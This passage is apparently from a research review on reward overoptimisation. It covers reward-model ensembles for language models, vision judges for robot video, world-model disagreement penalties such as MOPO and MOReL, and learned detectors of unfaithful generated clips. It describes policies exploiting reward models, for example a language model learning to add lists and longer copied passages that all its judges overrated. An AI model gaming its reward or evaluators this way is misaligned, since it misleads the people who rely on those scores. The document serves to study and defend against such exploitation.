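The penalised reward is higher for A when λ is below 1.25 and higher for B when λ is above 1.25. Which ranking is right depends on why the third judge disagrees. The minimum gives the better ranking if A is a false success that only this judge detected, but the mean does if the robot's arm blocked the view and the judge missed a real success.

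The variance penalty can lower the reward when one model's score rises, because it penalises disagreement whether a model scores above or below the others. Scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 are at least as good as three scores of 0.6, but with λ above 3.75 the penalised reward ranks them lower. Using the minimum score avoids this problem, since raising one score never lowers the minimum.

All three rules assume that the judges use the same scale. Reward models for text often don't, because they learn from pairs of responses, and only the difference between the two scores matters in training. If one model adds 5 points to its score for every response to a certain question, its training loss doesn't change, but the minimum will almost never come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

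Robot judges often output a probability of success, which has a natural scale but may be overconfident. *RoboJev* (2026), an open judge for robot video, adjusts its raw scores for "true" and "false" with fixed offsets and a temperature to calibrate the probability. Ideally, about 70% of the rollouts that such a judge scores at 0.7 are real successes. If judges return only "pass" or "fail", taking the minimum means that a rollout passes only if every judge passes it. This saves computation, because the second judge only has to score the rollouts that the first one passed.

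### Results with language models

When a language model trains against a reward model for too long, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. This is called overoptimisation. To measure it without paying human raters, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the source of truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and an ensemble of reward models learned from these comparisons. In each experiment, the ensemble's members were all the same size, between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Human raters disagree about a quarter of the time, so some experiments reversed 25% of the labels. The gold model then scored the final responses.

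One set of experiments used best-of-*n* sampling, in which an unchanged language model writes *n* responses to each prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. With *n* as high as 12,500, the program has a good chance of keeping a response that the reward model overrates, even if such errors are rare. When the labels were correct, each of the three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but using the mean led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

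Coste and colleagues also trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method closely related to GRPO. The minimum and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimisation, and adding a weak KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its original behaviour, eliminated it. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably limited performance.

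Disagreement among the judges helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward responses that some judges overrated. Four judges worked better than three, and a fifth added little.

Zhai and colleagues got a similar result with adapters. A policy trained on the mean score of their five adapters overoptimised heavily, and subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the mean removed the problem. They warn that such a penalty can also discourage good but unusual responses.

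Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoided the cost of an ensemble by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Let *e* be the vector of features that the model's last layer receives for a response. The method adds up the products *ee*ᵀ for all responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, to get a matrix *M*. The uncertainty is

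*U* = *b*√(*e*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*e*)

where *b* is a constant. With only one feature, *M* is roughly the sum of its squared values in the training data. If 100 training responses had a value of 1, a new response with the same value has an uncertainty of *b*/10. If only one training response had that value, the uncertainty is about *b*. *U* therefore measures how little the training data has to say about responses of this kind.

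Zhang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on *U* from the reward and compared the resulting policy with one trained against an ensemble of three smaller reward models. GPT-4 and human raters preferred the penalised policy's responses in 39.5% of dialogues and the ensemble policy's in 31%. For summaries, the figures were 64% and 26%. A more elaborate method, which optimises the policy against the worst reward function still plausible given the data, did even better. It beat ordinary PPO on summaries by 75% to 18%, but part of this gain came from good reference summaries that the method also used. Its lead over a version of PPO with the same references was 55% to 39%.

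### Errors that all the judges share

Eisenstein and colleagues confirmed that ensembles help, and that they help more when their members are built on different base models. They had reward models pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with a summary from the original policy. The larger model preferred the pick 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the choice used the mean score of five reward models with the same base, and 90.0% when the five had different bases. The rule for combining scores mattered less. Using the minimum instead of the mean with different bases gave 88.3%.

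Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of the ensemble made. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses contained a list, and raters hadn't favoured those responses. After training against an ensemble built on five different base models, about half of the policy's responses contained one. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. A reward for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, all the reward models overrated the same feature, so averaging their scores didn't help.

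Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles estimate uncertainty, which they do well for borderline cases but underestimate far from the training data. There, all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement looks like confidence. The gold-model design probably hides some of these errors. Coste and colleagues' ensemble learned from the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates lists, the ensemble will too, and the final evaluation will count the extra lists as an improvement.

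Ensembles sometimes fail even with a gold model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies against ensembles of four reward models. The policies still overoptimised, whether the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty. A reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of response pairs when the policy's response used only word choices that the training data supported, but on 58.1%, not much better than chance, for other responses. Those other responses became more common as training went on.

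Adding judges helps much less if they make the same errors. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a test of one vision-language judge on 50 successes and 50 failures by real robots. The judge passed 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures. If three judges had these error rates and their errors were independent, all three would pass only 0.1% of failures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 8% of failures fooled all three, the ensemble would still pass those 8% after adding more judges that they also fool.

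| Judges | Successes passed | Failures passed | False share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 66% | 10% | 58% |
| All of three, independent errors | 29% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 73% | 2.8% | 26% |
| All of three, 8% of failures fool all | 29% | 8.0% | 71% |
| Two of three, 8% of failures fool all | 73% | 8.1% | 50% |

In the fourth row, the ensemble is worse than a single judge. Requiring unanimity rejects most of the real successes, because each judge misses different ones, but keeps nearly all of the false successes. A two-thirds majority is safer here, but half of the rewards are still false.

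Developers can estimate the shared error rate before training by running all the judges on recordings of real failures and counting those that every judge passes. This gives only a starting value, because the policy may learn to produce more of the failures that all the judges miss.

### Judges of images and robot video

Image generators offer closer evidence, since their reward models also judge generated pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that contained artifacts. Counting ties as half, the models preferred the clean image in 39% to 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models often missed the artifacts. An object detector, for example, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

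Hong and colleagues then trained an image generator against a model of human taste, against the object detector, and against both. On a standard benchmark, the generator scored 0.45 for realism with the taste model, 0.41 with the detector and 0.48 with both. Adding a judge with a prompt tuned to spot artifacts raised the score to 0.58. The first two rewards measured different things, but neither checked whether a tennis racket had the right shape, so combining them still missed such errors. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also recommends training on several rewards at once, after a generator trained only to include the requested objects began to leave out backgrounds.

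*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses extra judges more selectively. It trains on only one reward, and two other judges help identify images that this reward may be overrating. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats under the main reward, minus the average share it beats under the other two. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch under the main reward, but only 30% and 40% under the others, gets an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. Because the method compares ranks, the judges don't need a common scale, and an image isn't flagged if the extra judges rank it higher than the main one does. Only the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty receive a KL penalty.

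He and colleagues tested this on a generator that had to draw legible text. Ordinary GRPO raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered image quality from 9.70 to 8.11, as scored by a quality model not used in training. With the full method, accuracy reached 0.92 and quality was 9.75. The method also updates the reference policy and rewards variety, so these results can't be attributed to the extra judges alone. He and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale to video generators, which need much more compute.

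No published study appears to have measured an ensemble of different judges inside a generated world. Existing systems rely on one judge and try to make it stricter. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o, with a prompt warning that the video may contain artifacts. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge passed too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no, so it now requires the judge to assign "yes" a probability above 0.8. This change substantially reduced false successes.

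We also don't know whether robot judges share many errors, but some of their mistakes look easy for a second model to repeat. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a test in which a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt full marks, although the last frame showed the monkey in the air above the towel. From one camera, a toy above a towel can look much like a toy on it.

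### Asking one judge several times

A cheaper way to get several opinions is to sample several answers from one judge, for example five, and require four votes for success. If a judge answers "success" with probability *q* on a given clip, and the answers are independent, the clip passes with probability

5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

Voting works very well against occasional errors. If the judge calls a failure a "success" in 10% of its answers, that failure passes the vote only 0.05% of the time. But if the judge consistently gets a failure wrong, calling it a "success" in 90% of its answers, it passes 92% of the time. When *q*, the share of answers that say "success", is above about 0.87, a failure is more likely to pass the vote than to pass on a single answer. Voting also rejects many real successes when the judge's answers are mixed. A success with a *q* of 0.6 passes only 34% of the time.

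Five votes therefore reduce random error but not the judge's systematic errors, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit. If the judge answers without reasoning first, reading the probability of "yes" from the model provides much the same information in a single pass.

### When the footage itself is wrong

Even a perfect set of reward models can judge only what the video shows. If the world model draws fruit in a gripper that would really have come up empty, every competent reward model will score the attempt as a success. A reward model might reject the clip if the fruit visibly jumps or melts on the way, but a clean and plausible clip contains no sign of the error.

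Suppose the generated video wrongly shows success in 5% of 900 failed rollouts, or 45. A single judge that passes all 45 and misreads 10% of the other 855 rewards about 130 failures. Three such judges with independent errors, whose vote must be unanimous, reward about 46, including the 45 in which they read the video correctly. Adding more judges cannot reduce those 45, but a different world model, given the same actions, might show the gripper empty.

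The uncertainty penalty doesn't help with these clips either. All three judges give them high scores, so the variance is close to zero and the policy receives almost the full reward.

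## Can disagreement between world models be charged against the reward?

If three world models receive the same image and actions, and only two show the fruit in the gripper, at least one model is wrong. A developer can lower the reward for that rollout, or end it at the step where the predictions diverge, without knowing which one is wrong.

Researchers developed the idea between 2018 and 2020 on simulated robots that learn to run, hop or swim. Their world models were small networks that predicted joint angles and speeds instead of images. The reward came from a formula, such as forward speed minus effort, or from the world model itself, so there was no separate judge to mislead.

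### Training across an ensemble

When Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated swimming robot in a single world model, the predicted reward rose while the real reward fell. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO) presents their remedy, which was to train several world models on the same recordings, varying only the initial weights and the order of the training data. A randomly chosen model then predicts each step of an imagined rollout. This makes the agent's tricks unreliable, much as the higher temperature did in Doom. If a trick depends on one particular model out of five for three steps in a row, it works on average in only 1 of 125 attempts.

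The ensemble also determines when each round of policy training stops. After every five policy updates, the program runs the policy in each member and calculates the share of members in which the reward has improved. Training continues while that share exceeds 70%, or at least four of five members. If the share stays too low for 25 updates, the robot collects more real experience (usually 3,000 time steps), the members retrain on all the data, and a new round begins.

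Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one member to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the robots with more complex movements. ME-TRPO matched methods without a world model with about a hundredth of their real data. Choosing a member's prediction at random also worked better than averaging. With the mean or median prediction, the reward of HalfCheetah, a running robot, fell again late in training, perhaps because an average is itself a single model with consistent errors. The runs took 10 to 110 hours on one graphics processor, mostly to train the ensemble.

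### A penalty or a full stop

ME-TRPO collects new real data in every round, but offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed set of recordings, so nothing corrects the world model once the policy begins to exploit it. Two methods from May 2020 instead penalize the policy for entering states where the world model is uncertain.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replace the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* with

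*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

where *u* estimates the world model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the price of uncertainty.

To see why this protects real performance, suppose that an agent takes one step in the world model and all later steps in reality. The world model can overstate the total reward only by placing the agent in a better next state than reality would have. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, one state can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ) more than another. If the predicted probabilities of the next state are wrong by at most *u*, that step overstates the total by at most γ*u*/(1 − γ). Replacing the real steps with imagined ones, one after another, and adding up the errors gives a limit for the whole rollout. With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty removes at least that much, so for every policy

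penalised reward in the world model ≤ real reward

Training thus raises a lower bound on real performance. Yu and colleagues also show that the best policy under the penalised reward falls short of any other policy π by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty that π encounters in the world model. The policy that made the recordings should encounter very little uncertainty, so the new policy should do at least about as well. The reversals described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* can still occur, but this bound limits how much real performance they can lose.

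The guarantee holds only if *u* never underestimates the error, which nobody can verify without the real dynamics. It also requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of about 1% in the probabilities cancels the largest possible reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues used λ between 0.5 and 5 and a rougher error estimate. Each model in their ensemble predicts a spread around its best guess, and *u* is the largest of these spreads. They tested disagreement between the models' best guesses as an alternative.

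*MOReL*, by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), uses four world models to predict the next state and measures their disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the agent moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every remaining step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, which ends the rollout at that point and gives no further reward.

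Suppose a robot has four steps to put a cup on a plate, and its gripper closes just beside the cup. Three world models predict the cup's height after each step. Model 1 happens to supply the state from which all three make their next prediction.

| Step | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Close gripper | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm |
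| Lift | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.4 cm | 9.6 cm |
| Place on plate | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1.2 cm | 0.2 cm |

A judge sees the cup on the plate and returns a reward of 1. MOPO's rule subtracts a penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, leaving a reward of 0.5, if *u* is the largest difference, λ is 0.05 per centimetre and there is no discounting. MOReL's rule, with a threshold of 5 cm and κ = 1, stops the rollout at the lift and gives −1 for the remaining step. A careful grasp with 2 cm of disagreement in total would earn 0.9 under MOPO's rule and 1 under MOReL's.

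The models' predictions differ for only one step. After the lift, all three models start from a state in which the gripper holds the cup, and their predictions match from there. Comparing only the last step would miss the error.

GRPO can also cancel the penalty in MOPO's rule, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that the false success earns 0.5 and the other seven rollouts in its group earn 0. The false success then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as without a penalty. The penalty matters only if the group contains a better rollout. If one of the seven is the careful grasp, with a reward of 0.9, the advantages are +2.27 for the real success and +1.02 for the false one. Without the penalty, both would be +1.73.

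If all eight rollouts in a group failed, small differences in the penalty would become full-sized advantages and push the policy toward familiar movements that don't work. A developer can prevent this by penalising only the rollouts that the judge passes, or by discarding rollouts on which the world models disagree too much.

### What the penalties achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on recordings of simulated robots. Two of the tasks required behaviour that the recordings didn't show. One robot had to learn to jump using data from running, and a four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle using data from running straight ahead. The table gives average total rewards.

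| Penalty | Running | Walking | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement between members | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted spread | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Real prediction error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

The penalty made no difference in the running task and a modest difference in the walking task, where results varied widely between training runs. It was essential when the policy had to go beyond the data. The last row uses the real error, which only a simulator can supply, and its results are not much better than those from the estimates.

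The penalty can't supply missing knowledge, though. When the angle increased to 60 degrees, the average reward was 841, close to the recordings' average (847) and far below their best (1,954). At 90 degrees, the average reward was −503.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with earlier offline methods on 20 combinations of robot and data. MOReL had the best average in 12, against 5 for the next best method. Without the HALT state, the policy's real reward often collapsed after a few hundred updates. With it, the real reward rose almost steadily, and the reward in the penalised world never substantially exceeded it. Results still depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. On the four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a half-trained policy but 1,001 with data from random movements.

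D4RL is a benchmark of recorded robot movements on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOReL averaged 64.4 on it and MOPO 36.6. MOReL used a later release of the benchmark with better recordings, so the scores don't show that its full stop works better than MOPO's gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues favour the gradual penalty, arguing that it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

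### Does disagreement follow the real error?

These methods need an uncertainty measure that is high where the world model is wrong, especially on the movements that a policy has learned to exploit. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies without a penalty, chose the five whose rewards the world model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator to measure each step's real error.

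The best measure overall was the ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the disagreement between members with the spread each predicts. On HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.82 for recordings of other policies but only 0.61 for the exploiting ones. (A rank correlation of 1 means the measure sorts the steps exactly by error.) The measures from MOPO and MOReL each fell to 0.58. On Hopper, a hopping robot, the standard deviation scored 0.79 on both kinds of data. Two other published measures were nearly useless on HalfCheetah, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.13.

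Lu and colleagues also found that errors tend to come in spikes, after which a rollout can return to plausible states. They tested how well each measure flagged the worst 1% of steps. The ensemble's standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, so about a quarter of the steps it flagged were among the worst 1%, averaged over thresholds. That is far better than the 1% expected by chance, but a strict threshold would still cut off many sound rollouts.

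The measures detected errors more reliably than unfamiliar data, and sometimes indicated high certainty far from the recordings. This can be useful, because a world model that is right about new situations gives the policy something new to learn from. But the certainty can also be unfounded, because neural networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features.

The best penalty weight, λ, also varied widely, from 0.2 to 39 in a search over 12 D4RL datasets, partly because the uncertainty measures have different scales. The best rollout length ranged from 5 to 47 steps. Tuning raised the average score from 34.2, in the study's own runs of MOPO, to 65.2. One automatic setting for all datasets, with 20-step rollouts, reached 49.0. Tuning for each dataset requires testing many policies in the real environment, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

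### The edge-of-reach objection

If the penalty works by compensating for model errors, a perfect world model should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the world model with the simulator itself. Every penalty was then zero, so all the penalty-based methods became the same algorithm, and it failed on most datasets. On one Hopper dataset it scored 17.2, compared with 106.6 for MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method that used a learned world model. On one Walker2d dataset it scored 7.2, compared with MOBILE's 87.7. HalfCheetah scores were mostly unaffected.

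Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Methods like MOPO start from a recorded state, simulate a few steps, and train a value network to estimate the future reward from each state. The training target for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Some states are so far from the recordings that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout. Their estimates are used in the targets for other states but are never corrected, because no rollout continues from them. If the network overrates such a state, the error spreads to the states that lead there, and the policy learns to go there.

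In a toy problem with perfect dynamics, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem completely. The D4RL runs fit this explanation too. Value estimates exploded although the rewards in the world model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones, so inflated rewards could not have been the cause. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where the edge-of-reach states also are, so the penalty keeps the policy away from them by accident. Sims and colleagues' method takes the minimum over several value networks and scored 101.6 on the same Hopper dataset with perfect dynamics.

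This weakens the D4RL results as evidence that penalties prevent exploitation, but it doesn't show that penalties can't prevent it. Sims and colleagues point out that world models for D4RL are unusually accurate, and they treat model error as a separate problem that may still need a penalty. ME-TRPO's swimming robot is a clearer case of exploitation, because its predicted reward rose while its real reward fell.

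The objection also applies only to some video-based training. GRPO has no value network and scores complete rollouts, so it has no edge-of-reach states. They could arise in a method that combines a value network with short imagined rollouts, which are commonly used to limit accumulating errors.

### Substitutes for an ensemble of video models

Ensembles are much less practical when the world model generates video. Wang and colleagues' generator has 1.3 billion parameters. Five such models would take five times as much training, and measuring their disagreement would take five generated clips for every action chunk. ME-TRPO needs only one clip per chunk because it picks a member at random, but it doesn't measure disagreement. In *WoVR+*, Jiang and colleagues list shorter rollouts and retraining of the world model among the existing remedies in video-based training, but they don't list ensembles.

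Video generators also start from random noise, so two models in an ensemble can produce different clips by chance even when both represent the scene correctly. A pixel comparison would count a shifted shadow as disagreement and might barely register a missing cup.

Sharing most of the network among the predictors takes less computation. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) use one recurrent network to summarise the last 32 time steps and feed five small output heads. They subtract λ times the variance of the five predictions from the reward. On recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, this variance rose along with the real error as the imagined rollout grew longer.

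The policy worked well only with an intermediate value of λ. At 0.5 or less, it earned high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. At 2.0 or more, it stayed where the model's uncertainty was low and learned too little. Li and colleagues also ran policies trained this way on a physical robot, and describe this as the first walking policy learned in a world model from recordings alone and then used on hardware. This is the best evidence that the penalty can help in the real world, but their world model predicts the robot's movement and contacts, not video.

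*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) combines five such heads with a threshold like MOReL's, so that rollouts can grow longer as the world model improves. It also tries a single network with dropout, which switches off random parts of it. Ten passes with different parts switched off give ten predictions to compare. This avoids training several heads, but each prediction takes more compute.

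For video, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add a small network, called a probe, to a single generator. The probe reads the generator's internal features and outputs, for each small part of each frame, the probability *q* that the generated content is within a chosen distance of the real content. It learns from recordings, where the real continuation is known, and one version minimises the Brier score,

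(*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. This loss rewards honest probabilities. If the generator is right 70% of the time in some situation, a *q* of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, while an overconfident 0.9 has a loss of 0.25. The probe needs no second video model, and its training doesn't alter the generator.

Mei and colleagues report that low confidence coincided with visible errors, and that the probe detected unfamiliar scenes and actions on a real robot arm. They tested the quality of these estimates, but not whether a policy trained with them succeeds more often. Using the probe as a penalty would also require a way to turn a map of probabilities into one number. If the cup fills 2% of the frame and confidence there drops from 0.95 to 0.20, the average over the frame falls only from 0.95 to 0.935. A useful penalty would have to focus on the objects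 that determine success.

*Imagine-RL* (2026) predicts visual and torque features instead of generating video. It derives a confidence from the prediction residuals and uses it when estimating the value of a situation, but subtracts nothing from the reward. Chen and colleagues approximate the penalty with a separately trained detector. Wang and colleagues do so by running the same generator again with fresh noise, which they present as a tractable version of the MOPO and MOReL penalties.

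### Shared errors and excessive caution

All of these penalties fail when the members all confidently make the same mistake. If model 3 in the cup example had also shown the cup rising, the disagreement would have been almost zero and the false success would have kept nearly its full reward under both rules. This is likely with near-success failures, which are so rare in the training footage that several models would probably all generate the same false grasp. Five heads trained on recordings without falls may also all wrongly predict that a legged robot stays upright.

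Sharing a network makes this worse. If the shared part gives a firm grasp and a near miss almost the same internal features, all five heads receive the same misleading input. Separate networks, different training data and more recordings of failures should reduce shared errors, but using separate networks removes most of the savings from sharing. Disagreement between world models also does not protect against a judge that misreads correct footage.

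Too strong a penalty causes the opposite problem, because the policy stays with what the data already shows. Suppose a familiar grasp succeeds 60% of the time with no disagreement, and a new one succeeds 90% of the time with a total disagreement of 0.4. Once λ exceeds 0.75, the penalised reward is higher for the familiar grasp. With a lower λ, the policy could learn the better grasp, but it could also learn any false success with the same imagined success rate and disagreement.

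## Can a trained detector tell which generated clips to trust?

Training several video models to compare their predictions takes a lot of compute. It takes less to train one extra network, a detector, to predict how far a generated clip departs from reality. The detector learns from recordings of what really happened, then scores imagined rollouts, for which no such recording exists. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* distinguishes the detector's task of estimating whether an imagined step can be trusted from the judge's task of estimating how good an imagined outcome is.

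HaWMPO, which Chen and colleagues released in September 2026, uses such a detector to lower the reward of doubtful clips.

### Learning from recordings

Chen and colleagues start from recorded robot trajectories, both successes and failures. Given the recorded actions, their world model generates eight frames at a time, and a program rates each eight-frame clip on four measures. Three compare the clip's image features (computed by DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network), scene depth, and motion paths with those of the real footage. The fourth, MUSIQ, rates image quality from the generated frames alone.

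The program rescales each measure to a value *q* between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and combines them into one error:

*h* = 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄) ÷ 4

A good clip might score 0.95 for features, 0.95 for depth, 0.9 for motion and 0.8 for image quality, which gives an error of 0.1. If an object moves the wrong way, the scores might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an error of 0.3.

The detector learns to predict *h* from the generated clip, the actions, the current frame and the first frame of the rollout. It never receives the real future frames, so it can also score imagined rollouts. The actions let it flag a clip that looks fine but doesn't match the commanded movement. A failed task doesn't count as an error, because the world model should show a failure when the actions would lead to one.

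### From a score to a reward

During training, the detector's score *H* reduces the judge's reward *R* for the same clip:

*R̂* = (1 − α*H*)*R*

The constant α sets how strongly *H* reduces the reward. Suppose the judge gives both example clips a reward of 1. With α = 0.3, the reward falls to 0.97 for the clean clip (*H* = 0.1) and 0.91 for the doubtful one (*H* = 0.3). With α = 1, the rewards fall to 0.90 and 0.70.

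GRPO then compares the clips across eight parallel rollouts. Chen and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, so advantages are slightly smaller than in the earlier examples. If only these two clips earn a reward, each would have an advantage of +1.62 without the detector. With α = 0.3, the advantages are +1.69 for the clean clip and +1.55 for the doubtful one, and with α = 1 they are +1.87 and +1.34. The effect is therefore mild. Real clips probably differ less than these two, because the detector's typical error of 0.025 and rank correlation of 0.93 with the targets suggest that the targets have a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

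As with the disagreement penalties, GRPO's normalisation can cancel or exaggerate the reduction. If the doubtful clip is the only one to earn a reward, its advantage is +2.47 whatever α is. If the judge gives all eight clips the same positive reward, the detector's scores alone determine the advantages. The detector can't create a preference among failed clips, because their rewards stay at zero.

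When the judge rewards only completion, scoring each clip separately can let an early error go unpenalized. Suppose the world model wrongly puts a cup in the gripper in the third clip, and the cup reaches the plate in the sixth. The detector may flag the third clip, but that clip earns no reward, so flagging it changes nothing. The sixth clip continues smoothly from the fifth, so the detector can find little wrong with it and leave its reward nearly intact. Applying the worst score so far to each later clip would address this.

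### Why a sharp picture can be wrong

To test the detector, Chen and colleagues had people label 50 clips from LIBERO, five for each of ten tasks. The labellers marked 18 as bad and 32 as good. The test measured the detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad clip a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

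| Measure | Needs the real footage | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | no | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Image features | yes | 0.91 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Depth | yes | 0.89 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Motion | yes | 0.89 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Image quality | no | 0.31 | 0.14–0.48 |

The detector did about as well as the measures that compare clips with the real footage. The test is too small to show that the detector is better than those measures, but the detector clearly beat image quality, which did worse than guessing. Image quality correctly ranked only 176 of the 576 possible pairs of a bad clip and a good one, because the bad clips usually looked better.

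MUSIQ can penalise blur or noise, but it cannot detect from a finished frame that the gripper should be empty. The world model is trained to produce frames that resemble its training footage, so it can render a false grasp as cleanly as a real one. When it lacks data, it may substitute something familiar. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a model that reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a maze from its training data. *WorldArena* (2026), the benchmark from which Chen and colleagues adapted their measures, found across 14 world models that high visual quality did not necessarily mean usefulness for robot tasks.

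Chen and colleagues conclude that image quality shouldn't be used to judge whether a clip is faithful. Its correlation with their other measures was close to zero or weakly negative. Yet it makes up a quarter of the detector's training target, so an accurate clip loses some reward if it is blurry, and a false clip gets some back if it is sharp. Dropping image quality from the target would be an easy improvement to test.

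### Did the policy improve?

Chen and colleagues began with a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task and trained it for 200 steps with and without the detector. The table gives success rates in LIBERO as percentages.

| Suite | Before training | Without detector | With detector (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
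| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

If each figure comes from the usual 500 episodes, only the 8-point gain on Spatial is too large to be explained by chance in testing. Spatial also showed gains earlier in training, of 11.6 points after 80 steps and 9.8 after 120. On Object, results with the detector were better after 80 and 200 steps but worse after 120. Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so even the Spatial gain could partly reflect a lucky run.

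Raising α to 1 increased success on Goal to 66.2%, 2.2 points higher than training without the detector. Chen and colleagues explain that errors accumulate more severely in Goal rollouts, so a stronger penalty helps. But they compared three values of α (0.1, 0.3 and 1) on the same suites they used for the results. If all three were equally good, picking the best of three 500-episode tests would add nearly two points by luck. Choosing α on other tasks would make the test fairer.

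The version without the detector is also the study's main baseline. It reproduces WoVR, Jiang and colleagues' method, but omits the periodic refresh of the world model. Chen and colleagues argue that a refresh would help both versions equally. This isn't certain, because refreshing the world model removes some of the errors the detector is meant to catch.

They also tested the policies on a G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and hang headphones on a stand. The policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the WoVR baseline and 27 for the policy before reinforcement learning. The lead over WoVR is 7.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from an 11-point loss to a 26-point gain. It would take about 250 attempts per method to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

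### Keeping the detector up to date

HaWMPO trains its detector once, before reinforcement learning, and keeps it fixed while the policy changes. Hansen and Wang found that a world model's errors concentrate in situations that are rare in its training data. A policy that moves into such situations may also leave the detector's training data, so the detector is likely to be least accurate where the world model makes the most errors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, likewise notes that the credibility of learned checkers, which take few resources to run, depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data.

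The confidence probe that Mei and colleagues built into a video generator also has this limitation. Its theoretical guarantee of calibrated probabilities covers only the training distribution. Even on a standard test set, its confidence correlated with the actual error at only −0.37 and −0.17 in two versions of the method. These correlations are for small parts of frames, which are harder to score than whole clips.

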